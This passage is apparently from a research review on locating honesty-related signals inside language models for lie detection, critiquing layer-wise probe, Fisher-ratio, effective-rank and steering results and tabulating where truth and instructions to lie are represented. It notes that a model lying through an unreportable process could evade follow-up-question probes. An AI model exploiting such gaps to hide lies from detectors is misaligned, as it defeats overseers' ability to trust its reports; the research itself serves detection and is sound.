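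A model can also use information without making it available for report. When a passage called for an adjective next, Claude supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the readouts only when the researchers had first asked what part of speech would come next. When the researchers suppressed the reportable representations, Claude kept writing fluent Spanish but said the language was French.

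For lie detection, this matters most for probes that read the model's reply to a follow-up question. The question may lead the model to represent a fact about its earlier answer in a form it can report, which would help the probe. But if the model lied through a process it cannot report on, the question might not have this effect, and the probe would miss a lie that was detectable elsewhere.

### How the geometry changes from layer to layer

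Another way to look for a location is to measure the shape of the activations at each layer. Zolfaghari did this for the pairs of models fine-tuned on correct and incorrect answers. One measure is the Fisher ratio:

F = (distance between the class averages)² / (variance within the classes)

The class-separation ratio is more informative than AUROC when probes are close to perfect, because it keeps growing as the classes move further apart. It increased with depth in all five models, reaching 767 at the last layer of Gemma-2-9B, although it must have fallen before it rose in Pythia-1.4B, where the lowest value of 3.2 occurred at layer 7.

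One would expect the ratio to rise with depth for any two fine-tuned copies, because each layer with different weights adds its own difference to the residual stream, and the differences accumulate. Without the ratio for the control copies, which had nothing to do with honesty, the curve does not show which layers carry an honesty signal.

The scale of the ratio is also hard to interpret. In Llama 3.1 8B it was already 7.3 at layer 0, the token embeddings. With normally distributed scores, that would mean an AUROC of at least 0.97. But the fine-tuning did not change Llama's embeddings, and the best layer of the original model reached only 0.81. One possible cause is that the separation was measured on the same examples used to compute the class averages, which exaggerates the separation when activations have thousands of dimensions.

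The second measure, effective rank, estimates how many directions the activations spread over. It is 1 if they all lie on a line.

| Model | Lowest effective rank | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.06 (layer 2) | 389 (layer 0) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.06 (layer 5) | 270 (layer 3) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.6 (layer 5) | 260 (layer 0) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 234 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60 | 188 |

Zolfaghari interprets this as a difference between architectures, with Llama and Qwen reducing the honest-dishonest distinction to nearly one direction and Gemma spreading it over many. But effective rank measures all variation in the activations, whether or not it is related to honesty. In one of the layers, 1% of the dimensions held 99.9% of the energy, and a few very large activation values can bring the rank close to 1 even if they are unrelated to honesty. In Qwen, the rank falls from its highest value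 to its lowest within two layers, which looks more like the sudden appearance of such values than the gradual formation of a concept.

Zolfaghari also computed how much the direction between the two classes turns from one layer to the next, but gives no values. A cosine near 1 between adjacent layers would suggest that the residual stream is just carrying the signal along, and a sudden drop would mark a layer that rewrites it.

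Zolfaghari tried to test whether the models use the dishonesty direction, but the results were inconclusive. The test added the direction to the honest copy's activations at the best layer and counted incorrect answers. In Llama, the share of incorrect answers rose from 53% to 80% when the direction was added, but it also rose to 78% when the direction was subtracted. Most of the Llama outputs that Zolfaghari inspected had turned into repeated words, so the edit had damaged the model instead of making it more or less honest. In the other models, the changes were mostly within the noise expected from 60 questions per setting.

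### One place, several places or everywhere

The table sets out where the evidence puts each variable. The depths come from different models, so small differences between them mean little.

| Variable | Model | Depth | Tokens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | Llama 3 8B | 38%, the layer tested | end of the statement | readable |
| Truth of a statement | Llama 2 13B | before the answer forms | end of the statement | used |
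| Instruction to lie | Llama 2 70B | 24–29% | not fixed to one token | used |
| Instruction to lie | Gemma 3, four sizes | 15–20% onwards | last token | readable |
| Persona's view | four model families | not established | includes the answer position | readable, little sign of use |
| Concepts the model could name | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38–92% | throughout the text | used |
| Next word | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 92% | latest token | used |

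Honesty-relevant information is spread across too many layers to be in a single place in the middle of the model. The range in Claude covers more than half of the model, and the lying heads in Llama 2 are outside that range. Even within Llama 3.3 70B, the layers that researchers chose for linear probes varied with the training data and tokens. The idea of a single place in the middle does have some support, since most of the selected layers are neither very early nor very late, and the right answer was best preserved in the middle layers of Mallen and colleagues' models.

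The evidence better fits the view that models represent different variables in different places. Marks and Tegmark found truth and the upcoming answer at different tokens of the same prompt. The Gemma probe that read a bit's value correctly and then backwards suggests a similar separation by depth. Roughly, a model may process the instruction in its early layers, evaluate the statement and use concepts it could name in the middle layers, and determine the next word in the last layers. This order combines results from several models, and none of these studies measured all four variables in a single model.

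The third picture, a signal spread over many layers, accurately describes what probes can read. Averaging probes over all layers helped predict untruthful answers, and a probe on every layer was the best detector of harmful content. However, a signal that one layer adds can stay readable in many later ones, so this picture is compatible with the second. To test whether the signal comes from one layer or many layers each contribute something new, a researcher could probe what each layer adds to the residual stream instead of the running total, and then remove those additions one at a time.

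Repeating the four rows about the Sun and the Earth with many claims in one model would test this directly. Probing for each variable at every layer and token would show where it can be read, and patching activations between rows would show where the model uses it. If the scholar's honest error depends on different layers or tokens than the assistant's lie, a detector could use that difference to tell a false statement the speaker believes from one the speaker doesn't believe.
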